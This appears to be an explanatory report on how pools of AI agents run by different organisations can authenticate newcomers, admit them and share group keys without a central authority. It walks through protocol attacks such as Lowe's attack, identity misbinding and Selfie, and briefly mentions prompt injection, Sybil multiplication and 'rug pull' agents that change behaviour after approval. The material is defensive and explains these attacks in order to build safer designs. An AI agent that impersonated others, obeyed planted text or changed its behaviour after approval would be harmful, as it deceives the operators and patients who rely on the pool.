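# Authenticating and Admitting AI Agents to Shared Pools Without a Central Trusted Party

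## What a group must settle before it admits an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, often without a person approving each step. Some agents work alongside agents that other organisations run. A deployment pool is a set of agents that share tasks, messages and resources. Each agent in it has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it. Every pool must decide which newcomers may join, check that each newcomer is who it claims to be, and keep the group's keys among its members. In most computer systems, one trusted body does this for everyone. Cryptographers have studied for decades how a group might manage without such a body. Their work covers admission control (who may join), mutual authentication (each side proving itself to the other) and group key agreement (deriving a shared secret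 that outsiders cannot compute). It is less clear how much of that work carries over to AI agents.

In a hypothetical pool of five agents, a hospital runs two, an insurer runs two and a laboratory runs one. The agents settle patients' claims together, exchanging test results, treatment codes and payment decisions over an encrypted channel. A sixth agent, run by a pharmacy chain, now requests to join. The four organisations have no central body that they all trust, so the group must find out for itself what it needs to know about the new agent before admitting it.

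### Four questions about one newcomer

The group first needs to know whether the newcomer holds the secret key that goes with the pharmacy's name. This check is called authentication, and it has to run in both directions because the pharmacy's agent also needs to know that it has reached the real pool. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital agent and an insurance agent that process a claim together. Without mutual authentication, a malicious third agent could pose as the hospital and submit fraudulent claims, or the insurer's agent might reject valid claims because it doubted where they came from.

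The group must separately settle authorisation, which covers whether a key holder may join and what it may do once inside. In another of South and colleagues' examples, a diagnostic agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with genuine but basic credentials that don't state its limits. The portal treats it as having a physician's full capabilities and opens every record to it, including a video that the agent cannot process. The physician who relies on its advice may then treat the patient wrongly.

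The pool may also need to know whether the newcomer is a distinct party. Suppose the five decide things by majority vote, and the pharmacy sends six agents instead of one, each with a different name and a valid key. The pharmacy can now outvote everybody else. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Checking the keys one at a time will not expose it, because each key is valid. Agents make the attack easier. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that anyone who has a model's weights (the trained numbers that produce its behaviour) can run many copies at once, and argues that uniqueness can't be enforced unless something ties each copy to hardware.

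The hospital's managers would probably ask first whether the agent will behave. Otsuka and colleagues observe that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that establishes what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. An outsider can also change the agent's behavior by planting instructions in text it reads, an attack known as prompt injection, without invalidating its keys or certificates.

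Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, a well-behaved agent can have its key stolen, and an agent whose key is secure can be one of six run by the same operator.

### The jobs of a central trusted party

Where a central trusted party exists, it usually does five jobs, and people tend to notice them only when it goes away:

- It vouches for keys, so that the hospital's agent can learn which public key is really the pharmacy's.
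- It guarantees distinctness, for instance by giving each organisation one account after a check of company records.
- It decides admission.
- It puts membership changes in order. If the insurer removes a member at the same moment as the laboratory adds one, everybody has to end up with the same list, and hence the same keys.
- It revokes: when a key leaks or a member misbehaves, it announces that the old credential no longer counts.

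"Without a central party" can mean removing any one of these. A pool might vote on newcomers but still rely on a commercial company to vouch for their keys. Or it might let each organisation vouch for its own agents but still send every join and removal through one server. People call both arrangements decentralised, but they have different weak points, so a result about "decentralised" admission means little unless the reader knows which jobs the group took over.

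### Keys, signatures and certificates

Modern authentication relies on key pairs. The pharmacy's agent generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it shares openly. Deriving the private key from the public one would take an infeasible amount of computing. The agent signs a message with its private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the message has been changed. To test the pharmacy's agent, the hospital's agent sends it a fresh random number to sign. If the number had been used before, an eavesdropper could replay a recorded answer.

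Signatures show who sent a message but do not hide it. For secrecy the two agents need a shared key, and they can make one in public by the Diffie–Hellman exchange. Both know a prime p and a base g, which need not be secret. The hospital's agent picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p. The pharmacy's agent picks b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each then raises what it received to its own secret power:

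(gᵇ)ᵃ = gᵃᵇ = (gᵃ)ᵇ (mod p)

With toy values p = 23, g = 5, a = 3 and b = 7, the agents send each other 10 and 17, and both compute 14. An eavesdropper who sees 10 and 17 can easily find the secrets by trial when the numbers are this small, but no one knows a feasible method on ordinary computers for the sizes in real use.

The exchange alone doesn't identify who is at the other end. An attacker on the line can run one exchange with the hospital and another with the pharmacy, read everything, and pass the messages along. The attack fails if both sides sign the values they send and each already has the other's true public key.

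That proviso again requires someone to vouch. On the web, certificate authorities do this. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain name, and a browser accepts it because the browser's maker lists the authority that signed it as trusted. A membership certificate works the same way but ties a key to a group. Somebody has to sign it, and most of the problem in a pool with no central trusted party is deciding who that should be.

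### Identifiers and credentials without one registry

An authority that hands out names can also take them back. Decentralised identifiers, or DIDs, are an attempt to remove the dependence on such an authority. W3C, the consortium that sets web standards, announced them as an official standard in July 2022 (W3C, 2022), and *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) is the current revision. A DID is a line of text in three parts: the letters "did", the name of a method, and a string that is unique within that method. Looking it up returns a DID document, a small file that typically lists public keys. The pharmacy needs nobody's permission to create a DID for its agent, and the agent needs none to prove control of it by signing with the matching private key.

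This helps the five members with vouching but not with distinctness. Sporny and colleagues intend each entity to have as many DIDs as it wants, so that people can keep different parts of their lives apart. That is sensible for privacy, but it also means the pharmacy could present a hundred DIDs. How decentralised a DID is depends on its method. The standard allows methods that build on centrally registered identifiers, and the register used to look up the DID's document can be a distributed ledger or an ordinary database.

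Verifiable credentials supply information about an owner's merits, which a DID lacks. *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a university (the issuer) that gives Pat (the holder) a signed statement that Pat is one of its alumni. Pat presents the statement to an employer (the verifier), whose software checks the signature. Issuers can also publish a list that shows which credentials they have suspended or revoked. In the pool, a licensing board might issue the pharmacy a credential, and the agent might present it to the hospital.

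The hospital would then know that the board made the statement and has not withdrawn it. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025) states that verifying a credential does not show that its claims are true, and that each verifier applies its own rules in deciding which issuers to believe about what. The hospital and the insurer might well decide differently. The scheme still relies on trust in issuers, but it doesn't require everyone to trust the same one. The five still have to agree on a rule for admission.

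### What is it that the key belongs to?

It is not obvious what "the sixth agent" is, though we have so far treated it as a single thing with a key. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought public comment on this problem in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked which metadata an agent's identity must include, whether that identity should be fixed or expire with the task, whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries and how to enforce that tie, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). However, Booth and colleagues limited the first round of work to agents inside an enterprise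 and put off external agents from untrusted sources, which, for the hospital, may include the pharmacy's agent.

The group could identify several things about an agent, one of which is its model. The hospital could learn which model the newcomer runs on from a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights, if it could be sure that the hash came from the newcomer's machine. But Otsuka and colleagues note that two deployments of the same weights have the same hash, even when their instructions make them behave quite differently. If the insurer and the pharmacy run the same open model, the hospital cannot use the hash to tell their agents apart.

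The key could also belong to the configured agent, which includes the code around the model, the prompt that sets its role, its tools and its credentials. This comes closer to what people mean by "the pharmacy's agent". But all of it can change, and Otsuka and colleagues locate most identity-related weaknesses at this level, because an attacker can inject instructions or steal credentials without touching the model. Or the key might belong to one running instance, a particular process on a particular machine. Existing cloud computing systems check properties of a process and then issue it a short-lived certificate, which distinguishes it from thousands of other copies with the same configuration. The certificate shows that the group is communicating with a trusted process, but doesn't guarantee what that process will do next.

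The difference between software and instance came up at IETF 127, a meeting of the body that writes internet standards. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) recounts a joint session of two working groups, one on OAuth and one on the identity of running software. OAuth is the common standard for giving a program limited access to an account, and by Flanagan's account, people have not always been precise about whether an OAuth client identifier names a piece of software or one instance of it. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft that predates the meeting, shows why this matters for agents. McGuinness writes that a platform registers one identifier and runs many agents under it at once, one for each user session or task, and the services they contact see only the platform's identifier. If the pharmacy worked this way, the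 laboratory could trace a bad request only as far as the pharmacy's platform.

How much a group needs to know about an agent depends on why it wants to identify the agent, a question Flanagan raises. To settle who pays when something goes wrong, an insurer needs the operator's identity and a record of the agent's authority. Deciding whether a request may proceed may require only proof of authority, which an agent can give without revealing who granted it. If the agent creates a subagent for part of a job, not everybody in the transaction needs to know where the subagent came from. Many organisations could not supply such detail anyway. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

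An agent often serves someone other than its operator, such as the patient in the pool of six, and Flanagan worries about identifying that person too closely. Asking an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview in secret reveals far more than visiting an airline's website. Identifiers that let services link an agent's actions across settings could expose the person even if no one names them.

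Identity can also mean consistency of character. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether an agent keeps to a declared description of itself when the underlying model changes, and explicitly sets aside cryptographic identity. The test therefore can't show whether an agent is using its own key or a stolen one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a proposal that could link the two kinds of identity slightly. Under it, developers should signal material changes to a model, such as fine-tuning, and each change should trigger a fresh attestation, meaning new evidence of what the agent is running.

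Sources disagree about how new these problems are. Otsuka and colleagues hold that identity systems built for humans cannot be adapted to agents. Flanagan finds much of the discussion familiar, and a NIST post from August 2026 describes many of the difficulties as decades-old problems in identity management. The issue of copies and instances does seem to be old, since ordinary server software raises it too. It is harder to find a precedent for a member whose behaviour a stranger can redirect with a sentence, without changing its code or keys. This report treats the sixth agent in the scene as one running instance with its own private key, and the pharmacy as its operator.

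### What different kinds of evidence can show

A security proof for a protocol covers every attack within a stated model, including attacks nobody has thought of. The model specifies what the attacker can do and which mathematical problems are assumed to be hard. The proof offers no protection if the pharmacy's agent copies its private key into a chat message, because that leak falls outside the model. Measurements provide performance data that proofs leave out, such as how long a join takes as the group grows, but the results apply only to the machines, networks and group sizes tested.

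Prototypes show that such systems can be built, but their tests deserve a close look because the builders often play the attacker as well. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), for example, ties an agent's key to its network's weights on a blockchain and reports four rejections, all in tests that the operator scripted. The operator can still halt or seize the agent.

Deployed systems have been exposed to real users and real faults, and they show which central services people kept in practice, whatever the design permitted. A record without incidents is weaker evidence than it seems, since perhaps nobody attacked. Incident reports have the opposite bias. One good report proves that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, but it gives no failure rate without a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong. Still, incidents and behavioural tests are most of the available evidence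 on whether the sixth agent will behave, because the proofs take a member's honesty or dishonesty as given.

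## Proofs about two parties authenticating each other

Authentication is the best understood of the questions a pool has to settle about a newcomer, but researchers took a long time to agree on what it means. In *Entity Authentication and Key Distribution*, Bellare and Rogaway (1993) complained that hundreds of papers on the subject had appeared without a usable definition, and that a worrying share of the published protocols were later found to be broken. One of the most famous protocols also had a flaw, which was discovered two years after their paper.

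### A flaw in three messages

In *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, Needham and Schroeder (1978) wanted computers to identify each other with as little help as possible from network-wide services. They assumed that an intruder could access every communication path and copy, alter, replay or forge messages, but that each party had a secure environment for computing.

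Their public-key protocol has seven messages. Four only fetch public keys from a server, and parties that already have the keys can skip those four. Suppose the laboratory's agent, L, wants a session with the hospital's agent, H. Each picks a nonce, a random number for use only once: L picks n₁ and H picks n₂. Below, "locked for H" means encrypted with H's public key, so that only H can read the contents.

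1. L → H: (n₁, L) locked for H
2. H → L: (n₁, n₂) locked for L
3. L → H: (n₂) locked for H

Only H can open the first message, so when n₁ comes back, L has evidence that H is there. H gets the same kind of evidence about L when n₂ comes back. H did open the first message and L did open the reply, but H has no evidence that L meant its answer for H.

Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed how to exploit the gap. Lowe's attacker controls the network but is also one of its ordinary users, so other parties willingly open sessions with it. Let the attacker be the pharmacy's agent, P, and suppose that L contacts it for some legitimate reason:

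1. L → P: (n₁, L) locked for P
2. P, posing as L → H: (n₁, L) locked for H
3. H → L, but P intercepts it: (n₁, n₂) locked for L
4. P → L: the same message, unchanged
5. L → P: (n₂) locked for P
6. P, posing as L → H: (n₂) locked for H

H now has a complete session that it attributes to L. P broke no encryption, but got L to decrypt the reply from H that P couldn't read. P also knows both nonces. If later messages use them as proof of origin, as some designers had suggested, P can keep sending messages to H as L. In Lowe's example, H is a bank, and the next message is an order to move £1,000 from L's account to P's.

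The fix is for H to include its own name in the reply, which becomes (H, n₁, n₂) locked for L. P can still forward this, but L is in a session with P and expects to find P's name there, so it stops. Lowe took this as an instance of Martín Abadi and Roger Needham's rule that a message should name a party if that party's identity is essential to what the message means. Needham and Schroeder had followed the rule elsewhere in the 1978 paper, explaining that a key server's reply must name the intended partner because otherwise an intruder could substitute someone else, but they didn't apply it to the reply that one agent sends to the other.

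In 1995 Lowe conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe. Lowe (1996), in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, used a program that checks models of protocols to show that the protocol was secure in a small system, then proved that this implies security in a system of any size. This kind of analysis assumes that nobody can decrypt a message without the key.

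Evidence that the laboratory's agent is active somewhere does not show a pool that the agent is at the other end of this session, so the protocol has to tie both names to the session. P was a legitimate user throughout, so the threat includes insiders as well as outsiders on the wire.

### What a proof has to define

Bellare and Rogaway wanted a definition that would cover attacks nobody had listed. In their model, the parties never exchange messages directly. Every message goes to the attacker, who can deliver it, change it, delay it, or send it to somebody else, and who can also start any number of new sessions between any parties. Since every message a party receives comes from the attacker, it's not obvious what it could mean for that party to have reached the right partner.

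They answer with the idea of a matching conversation. Two sessions match if each message that one side sent reached the other side unchanged and in order. The last message is an exception, because its sender can't know whether it arrived. A protocol then provides secure mutual authentication if it meets two conditions:

- When two sessions have matching conversations, both accept.
- The probability that any session accepts without a matching session at the partner it names is negligible.

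A probability is negligible if, for every constant c, it is below 1/kᶜ once k is large enough, where k is the security parameter (here, roughly the length of the key in bits). An attacker who relays every message faithfully will make both sides accept, but Bellare and Rogaway don't count this as an attack, since the attacker has done no more than a wire would.

One of the protocols that they proved secure is very short. A and B share a secret key, and each can compute a tag, a short code that depends on the message and the key. (Cryptographers call it a message authentication code, or MAC.)

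1. A → B: r₁
2. B → A: B, A, r₁, r₂, and a tag over all four
3. A → B: A, r₂, and a tag over both

Here r₁ and r₂ are random challenges, and the reply names both parties, which is the step missing from the 1978 protocol. The proof is a reduction. Any efficient attacker who could make a session accept wrongly could be used to tell the tagging function from a truly random one efficiently, which the proof assumes is impossible. The challenges have to be unpredictable, so the proof doesn't work with a simple counter, even though a counter never repeats.

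Usually the two parties also want a fresh session key, and Bellare and Rogaway define its secrecy by a guessing game. The attacker may ask for the keys of as many sessions as it likes. It then picks a finished session whose key it has not obtained from either side. A coin flip decides whether it receives the real key or a random string, and it has to guess which one it got:

advantage = Pr(correct guess) − ½

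The attacker's advantage over random guessing must be negligible. This test is demanding because an attacker who could work out even one bit of the key would do better than chance. The attacker may also hold the keys of other sessions, so a protocol passes only if a key leaked from one session doesn't help the attacker with another.

The attacker in this model is an outsider who doesn't have the players' long-term key. Bellare and Rogaway mention that the players could be an entire pool sharing one key. In that case, the theorem covers attacks by outsiders but not by a member who misuses the key.

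### Signed Diffie–Hellman, and TLS with two certificates

Agents from different organisations seldom start with a shared secret, so they use signatures. As we saw, signing the Diffie–Hellman values stops an attacker on the line from reading the traffic. It doesn't by itself settle whose session it is. Krawczyk, in *SIGMA* (2003), starts from the most natural version, in which the hospital's agent H contacts the pharmacy's agent P:

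1. H → P: gᵃ
2. P → H: gᵇ, P, and P's signature on (gᵃ, gᵇ)
3. H → P: H, and H's signature on (gᵇ, gᵃ)

An attacker, say the insurer's agent, lets the first two messages through, intercepts the third, and instead sends P its own name and its signature on the same two values. The signature is valid, so P records a session with the insurer, while H records a session with P, and both derive the same key. The attacker never learns that key, but if H sends a payment over the channel, P will credit it to the insurer. Whitfield Diffie, Paul van Oorschot and Michael Wiener discovered this attack earlier, and Krawczyk calls it identity misbinding.

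The attack violates consistency, a requirement that Krawczyk thinks people often overlook. Consistency means that if two honest parties hold the same session key, each identifies the other as its partner. A key exchange must provide this in addition to the usual requirements of authenticating the peer and keeping the key secret.

One fix is for each side to include the other's name in what it signs. A standard ISO protocol does this, and it has a security proof. Krawczyk's SIGMA, short for "sign and MAC", instead has each side compute a tag on its own name, using a key derived from the shared secret gᵃᵇ:

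1. H → P: gᵃ
2. P → H: gᵇ, P, P's signature on (gᵃ, gᵇ), and a tag on "P"
3. H → P: H, H's signature on (gᵇ, gᵃ), and a tag on "H"

The insurer's agent can still sign the two public values, but it can't make a tag on its own name because it doesn't know gᵃᵇ. The signatures protect the Diffie–Hellman values from tampering, and the tags tie the names to the key. Both are necessary, and removing the tags would turn this back into the broken protocol.

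Krawczyk's practical reason for preferring tags was privacy. In the ISO protocol, neither party can sign until it knows the other's name, so they must exchange names before either has proved its identity, and each ends up with a signed record that the conversation took place. In SIGMA, a party can prove its identity without knowing the other's name, and the parties can encrypt their names. Whoever goes first must still reveal its name to a party it hasn't authenticated, so no protocol can hide both names from an attacker who takes part in the exchange.

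SIGMA also provides forward secrecy, meaning that an attacker who steals a long-term key cannot use it to expose earlier sessions. This depends on both agents choosing new values of a and b for each session and erasing them afterwards.

This pattern is in everyday use. Transport Layer Security, or TLS, is the protocol that protects web connections, and Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, is the current text of the standard. On the web, usually only the server presents a certificate. When both sides do, the arrangement goes by the name mutual TLS, and the exchange runs as follows:

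1. The client sends a random number and its Diffie–Hellman value.
2. The server sends its own random number and value. Both sides can now derive keys, and they encrypt everything that follows.
3. The server asks for a certificate and sends its own, with a signature over the handshake so far. It ends with a message called Finished, which is a tag over the handshake, certificate included.
4. The client checks all of this and answers with its own certificate, signature and Finished message.
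5. The server checks these in turn, and application data can flow in both directions.

The signatures and the Finished tags serve the same purpose as in SIGMA. A 2016 slide deck, *TLS 1.3*, labels this exchange "Effectively SIGMA" and points out that the client's certificate stays hidden even from an active attacker. *A Cryptographic Analysis of the TLS 1.3 Handshake Protocol* (Dowling, Fischlin and colleagues, 2021) analyses this handshake and a shorter one based on a key that the two sides already share.

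The case for using certificates on both sides is fairly strong for agents. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* that on the web, the client is usually anonymous at the TLS level and identifies itself later with something like a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, so a thief can copy and replay it. Agents are peers, and with mutual TLS the receiving agent checks the sender before processing any content.

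### One key for the whole group

Giving every member of the pool the same secret key would be simpler than using certificates. TLS permits this in its pre-shared key mode, where two parties authenticate each other by showing that they know a secret agreed in advance. nadim.computer's *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019) gives the usual reasoning that, because only the client and the server know the key, each can safely take the other to be its partner.

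*Selfie* (Drucker and Gueron, 2019) describes a case where that fails even with two parties. Suppose the hospital's agent and the insurer's agent share a key, and either may open a connection to the other. When the hospital's agent tries to connect to the insurer's, an attacker sends the message back to the hospital's agent, which also accepts incoming connections. The agent's server side has the key, so it answers correctly, and its client side accepts the answer. The hospital's agent now has a session with itself but has recorded it as a session with the insurer. If the hospital needed the insurer's agreement to release a payment, its own agent might have given that agreement.

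Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of TLS. The attacker didn't need a key or break any cryptography. TLS 1.3 already had security proofs, but Drucker and Gueron found a gap in the proofs' assumptions. Housley, Hoyland and colleagues later stated in *Guidance for External Pre-Shared Key (PSK) Usage in TLS* (2022) that exactly one client and one server must know each key, and that they must never switch roles.

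A group key breaks that condition by design. Housley and colleagues describe an attack that is possible when three parties hold the same key. The hospital's agent opens a connection to the insurer's, and an outsider diverts it to the laboratory's. The laboratory's agent has the key, so its answer passes the check. The hospital's agent then records a session with the insurer, while the laboratory's agent records one with the hospital. This is another case of misbinding. Selfie is the special case in which the attacker diverts the connection back to its sender.

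The pool can prevent such diversions by including identifiers for both ends in the key derivation, one of the remedies that Housley and colleagues recommend. But they also warn that members who share a group key can always impersonate each other. I don't think identifiers could change that, because a member needs the key to check a tag and can use the same key to make that tag under any name. A group key can therefore show that some member is speaking, but not which one. Signatures avoid this problem because the public key that checks a signature can't produce it.

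Removing a member is also awkward, because everyone else needs a new key. The alternative is a separate key for each pair of agents. Six agents would need 15 keys, which is manageable, but a hundred would need 4,950.

### Where the first authentic key comes from

All the public-key results above assume that each party already has the other's correct public key. Krawczyk's model assumes a trusted certificate authority or some other trusted mechanism. Needham and Schroeder acknowledged the same dependence, noting that an intruder who can plant a false key for the key server can impersonate the server. There are five common ways to get a first key, which differ mainly in who vouches for it.

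With a certificate authority, a trusted party still vouches for agents and handles revocation, but the pool can limit the damage from a bad authority. Needham and Schroeder proposed several authorities, each with the final word on its own clients and no influence over anyone else's, so that a "shoddy authenticator" could not upset the whole system. Browsers are less strict and generally accept any authority on their list for any website. Some newer designs still depend on a trusted party. Budzyn and colleagues put agents' keys and identifiers on a blockchain, but they write that it "is not the root of trust". Their root of trust is SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs short-lived certificates.

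The members could also exchange keys beforehand, in person or over a channel they already trust. Housley and colleagues report that in many industrial systems somebody types the key into each device, sometimes on a numeric keypad, and that some manufacturers build keys in and print them on a label. This requires no outside authority because the operators' staff or the manufacturer vouch for the keys, but they also have to revoke them device by device. This is probably the best method for five agents, but it would be unworkable for a pool whose members start new agents every few minutes.

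Trust on first use doesn't need a third party to vouch for a key. An agent accepts whatever key it sees at first contact, remembers it, and raises an alarm if the key later changes. This is safe only if no attacker was present at first contact. The alarm is also ambiguous, because a reinstalled machine and an impostor both present a new key. I expect this method to suit AI agents badly, because if every running instance has its own key and lasts for one task, nearly every contact is a first contact.

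An identifier can also be derived from the key itself, for instance as a hash of the public key. Some DID methods and the addresses of Tor hidden services work this way. Nobody has to vouch that the key and the identifier belong together, because anyone can recompute the hash. But somebody still has to tell the hospital which identifier is the pharmacy's. Revocation is also harder, because a member whose key has leaked needs a new identifier. And as with DIDs in general, one operator can have as many identifiers as it likes.

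In a web of trust, which the email encryption program PGP made popular, members sign statements about each other's keys and accept a stranger if a chain of these statements leads to it. Each member decides whose statements to trust, but members may be careless about what they sign. Krawczyk notes that many webs of trust never check whether a person registering a public key holds the matching private key. Without that check, an attacker can break the Station-to-Station protocol, a predecessor of SIGMA in which each side encrypts its signature with the session key. The attacker registers the hospital's public key under its own name and then swaps the names in the last message, so the hospital's signature verifies as the attacker's. SIGMA prevents this attack because the attacker can't make the tag on its own name. A pool therefore can't choose its source of first keys and its protocol independently.

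All five methods concern vouching and, to varying degrees, revocation. They mostly do not address the other jobs of a central party, though a certificate authority might help with distinctness.

### What a member can conclude

Suppose the hospital's agent has just completed a SIGMA-style exchange with the pharmacy's agent and holds a session key K. We assume that the public key really is the pharmacy's, that only the pharmacy's agent has the private key, and that the signatures, tags and Diffie–Hellman exchange are as hard to break as people believe. Then, except with negligible probability:

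- the holder of the pharmacy's private key took part in this exchange;
- if the pharmacy's agent also completed a session with key K, it has the hospital's agent down as its partner;
- no third party can tell K from a random string.

The "if" in the middle is needed because, in the three-message version, the agent that sends the first message also sends the last one and can't know whether it arrived. Krawczyk adds a fourth message, an acknowledgement, for cases where that agent needs to know.

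This is a strong result, but it establishes little about the pharmacy's agent. It assumes that nobody else has the private key. A thief with a copy can run the same program and send the same kinds of messages, so no test based on the messages could tell the two apart. Krawczyk's model includes no guarantees for sessions run by a party whose long-term key the attacker has taken. It would be no easier to detect if the pharmacy gave the key to a contractor, or if its agent passed every question to another company's agent and signed the answers.

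The result doesn't cover which software an agent runs either. If the pharmacy replaces the model behind its agent, the key and certificate can stay the same, and handshakes will still succeed. One attempt to fill this gap is to bind a hardware report of the loaded software to the TLS session.

Bellare and Rogaway's model does not represent why an agent wants a session. It treats each party as a function whose inputs are a security parameter, two names, a secret key, the conversation so far and some random bits. The function's outputs are the next message, a decision to accept or reject, and possibly a session key.

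I am therefore surprised that South and colleagues (2025) say mutual authentication ensures that agents can "trust each other's intentions, capabilities, and authority". I think they are partly right about authority and capabilities, because authentication shows that the agent holds the key to which an issuer's credentials refer. But it doesn't show what the agent intends. In Lowe's attack, the laboratory's agent correctly authenticated the pharmacy's agent, which was using the laboratory's agent to deceive the hospital. Lowe's repair stops the impersonation, but the pharmacy's agent may still be dishonest.

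Needham and Schroeder's assumption of a secure environment is also hard to accept for an agent that a stranger can redirect with planted text. The operator can also be the attacker. Budzyn and colleagues describe the "rug pull", in which an attacker offers a useful agent, waits until others have approved it, and then changes what it does. If the agent keeps its key, every handshake will still succeed.

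## Proofs about group keys, from Diffie–Hellman rings to Messaging Layer Security

Once the five agents in the pool have authenticated each other, they need a key that all five hold and nobody else does. One agent could choose a key and send it to the other four, but Burmester and Desmedt objected in *A Secure and Efficient Conference Key Distribution System* (1994) that this agent would do far more work than the rest. They proposed a protocol in which every member contributes a secret and does the same amount of work.

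### A ring of neighbours

The n members are arranged in a ring, so member 1 comes after member n. As in the two-party exchange, everyone knows a prime p and a base g.

1. Each member i picks a secret rᵢ and broadcasts zᵢ = g^(rᵢ) mod p.
2. Each member broadcasts Xᵢ = (zᵢ₊₁ / zᵢ₋₁)^(rᵢ) mod p.
3. Each member computes K = g^(r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + rₙr₁) mod p.

To see why step 3 is possible, write Aᵢ for g^(rᵢrᵢ₊₁), the ordinary Diffie–Hellman secret of members i and i+1. The group key K is the product of all n of these. A member can work out only two of them directly, the ones it shares with its neighbours on either side. But raising zᵢ₊₁ to the power rᵢ gives Aᵢ, and raising zᵢ₋₁ to the same power gives Aᵢ₋₁, so

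Xᵢ = Aᵢ / Aᵢ₋₁

A member that knows one A can therefore multiply it by the next X to get the next A, and so on around the ring. An eavesdropper sees all the ratios but has no A to start from.

Take three members with p = 23, g = 5 and secrets 2, 3 and 5:

| Member | Secret r | Broadcasts z | Broadcasts X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 | 15 |

Member 1's value is X₁ = (10/20)² = (1/2)². Dividing by 2 modulo 23 is the same as multiplying by 12, because 2 × 12 = 24, which leaves remainder 1. So X₁ is 12² = 144, which leaves remainder 6.

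Working modulo 23, member 1 raises member 3's value to its own secret exponent and gets 20² = 9. It multiplies this by X₁ to get 9 × 6 = 8, then multiplies that by X₂ to get 8 × 11 = 19. The key is the product of the three results, 9 × 8 × 19 = 11. Member 2 starts from 2³ = 8 and gets 19 and then 9. Member 3 starts from 10⁵ = 19 and gets 9 and then 8. All three members multiply the same numbers, so they all get 11. The formula gives the same key, since the exponent is 6 + 15 + 10 = 31 and 5³¹ = 11.

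The protocol takes two rounds however many members there are. Burmester and Desmedt proved that an eavesdropper who could compute K could also solve the Diffie–Hellman problem. Their proof covered even numbers of members, and for odd numbers they had one member act as two. The proof did not rule out that an eavesdropper might learn part of the key.

Katz and Yung closed both gaps in *Scalable Protocols for Authenticated Group Key Exchange* (2003). They assumed that nobody can efficiently tell g^(xy) from a random element of the group after seeing gˣ and gʸ. Their proof replaces the neighbours' secrets A₁, A₂, … with random elements, one at a time. An eavesdropper who noticed any replacement would have broken the assumption. Once all the secrets have been replaced, the X values reveal only ratios between random elements. These ratios always multiply to 1 (in the example, 6 × 11 × 15 = 990,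 which leaves a remainder of 1), so they give only n − 1 independent facts about n unknowns, and every value of K remains equally likely.

The proof needs a group with a prime number of elements. The toy example does not meet this requirement, because the powers of 5 modulo 23 take 22 values. An eavesdropper could tell from each z whether the secret behind it is odd or even.

### Adding names and signatures

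All of this concerns an attacker who only listens. The protocol does not tie a z to its sender, and Burmester and Desmedt noted that anybody could impersonate a member. An outsider who blocks the insurer's messages and substitutes its own obtains the group key, while the other members believe they share it with the insurer.

Burmester and Desmedt added an authentication scheme of their own. Katz and Yung instead built a compiler, a recipe that converts any group protocol that is safe against eavesdroppers into one that is safe against an attacker who controls the network:

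1. Every member broadcasts its name and a fresh nonce.
2. Every member stores the list of names and all the nonces.
3. The members run the original protocol, but each signs every message together with its sequence number, the full list of names and all the nonces.
4. A receiver aborts unless the sender is on the list, the sequence number is the next one due, and the signature is valid.

The nonces stop an attacker from replaying messages from an earlier run. The list of names stops the attacker from moving a message between two groups with different members, much as Lowe's repair stopped the pharmacy from reusing the hospital's reply. The compiler adds one round, so the ring protocol takes three rounds.

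Katz and Yung bound the attacker's advantage by a sum of three terms:

advantage ≤ (a + b)·ε + N·σ + (b² + 2ab + N·a²) / 2ᵏ⁺¹

Here a is the number of runs the attacker only watches, b is the number of messages it sends, N is the number of potential members, and k is the length of a nonce in bits. The first term contains ε, the best an eavesdropper can do against one run of the original protocol. The second contains σ, the chance of forging a signature. The third is the chance that somebody picks the same nonce twice. With 128-bit nonces, the third term is about 2⁻⁴⁹ for an attacker who sends a trillion messages and watches no runs.

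The theorem includes forward secrecy, because the members choose fresh secrets for each run, as in SIGMA.

It does not cover dishonest members, who could send different values to others in the group and leave them with keys that don't match. Katz and Yung suggest that each member sign and broadcast a value computed from the key to reveal any mismatch, although an attacker can still withhold messages from some members. *Efficient Compilers for Authenticated Group Key Exchange* (Tang and Mitchell, 2005) proposes two compilers that add such confirmation and also cover malicious insiders. The more efficient one relies on a trusted third party.

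### Why changing membership called for trees

When somebody joins or leaves a ring, the members need a new key, and Katz and Yung have them rerun the protocol from the start. This takes only three rounds, but every member has to be online for all of them. If the laboratory's agent is down for maintenance, the others can't admit or remove the pharmacy's agent.

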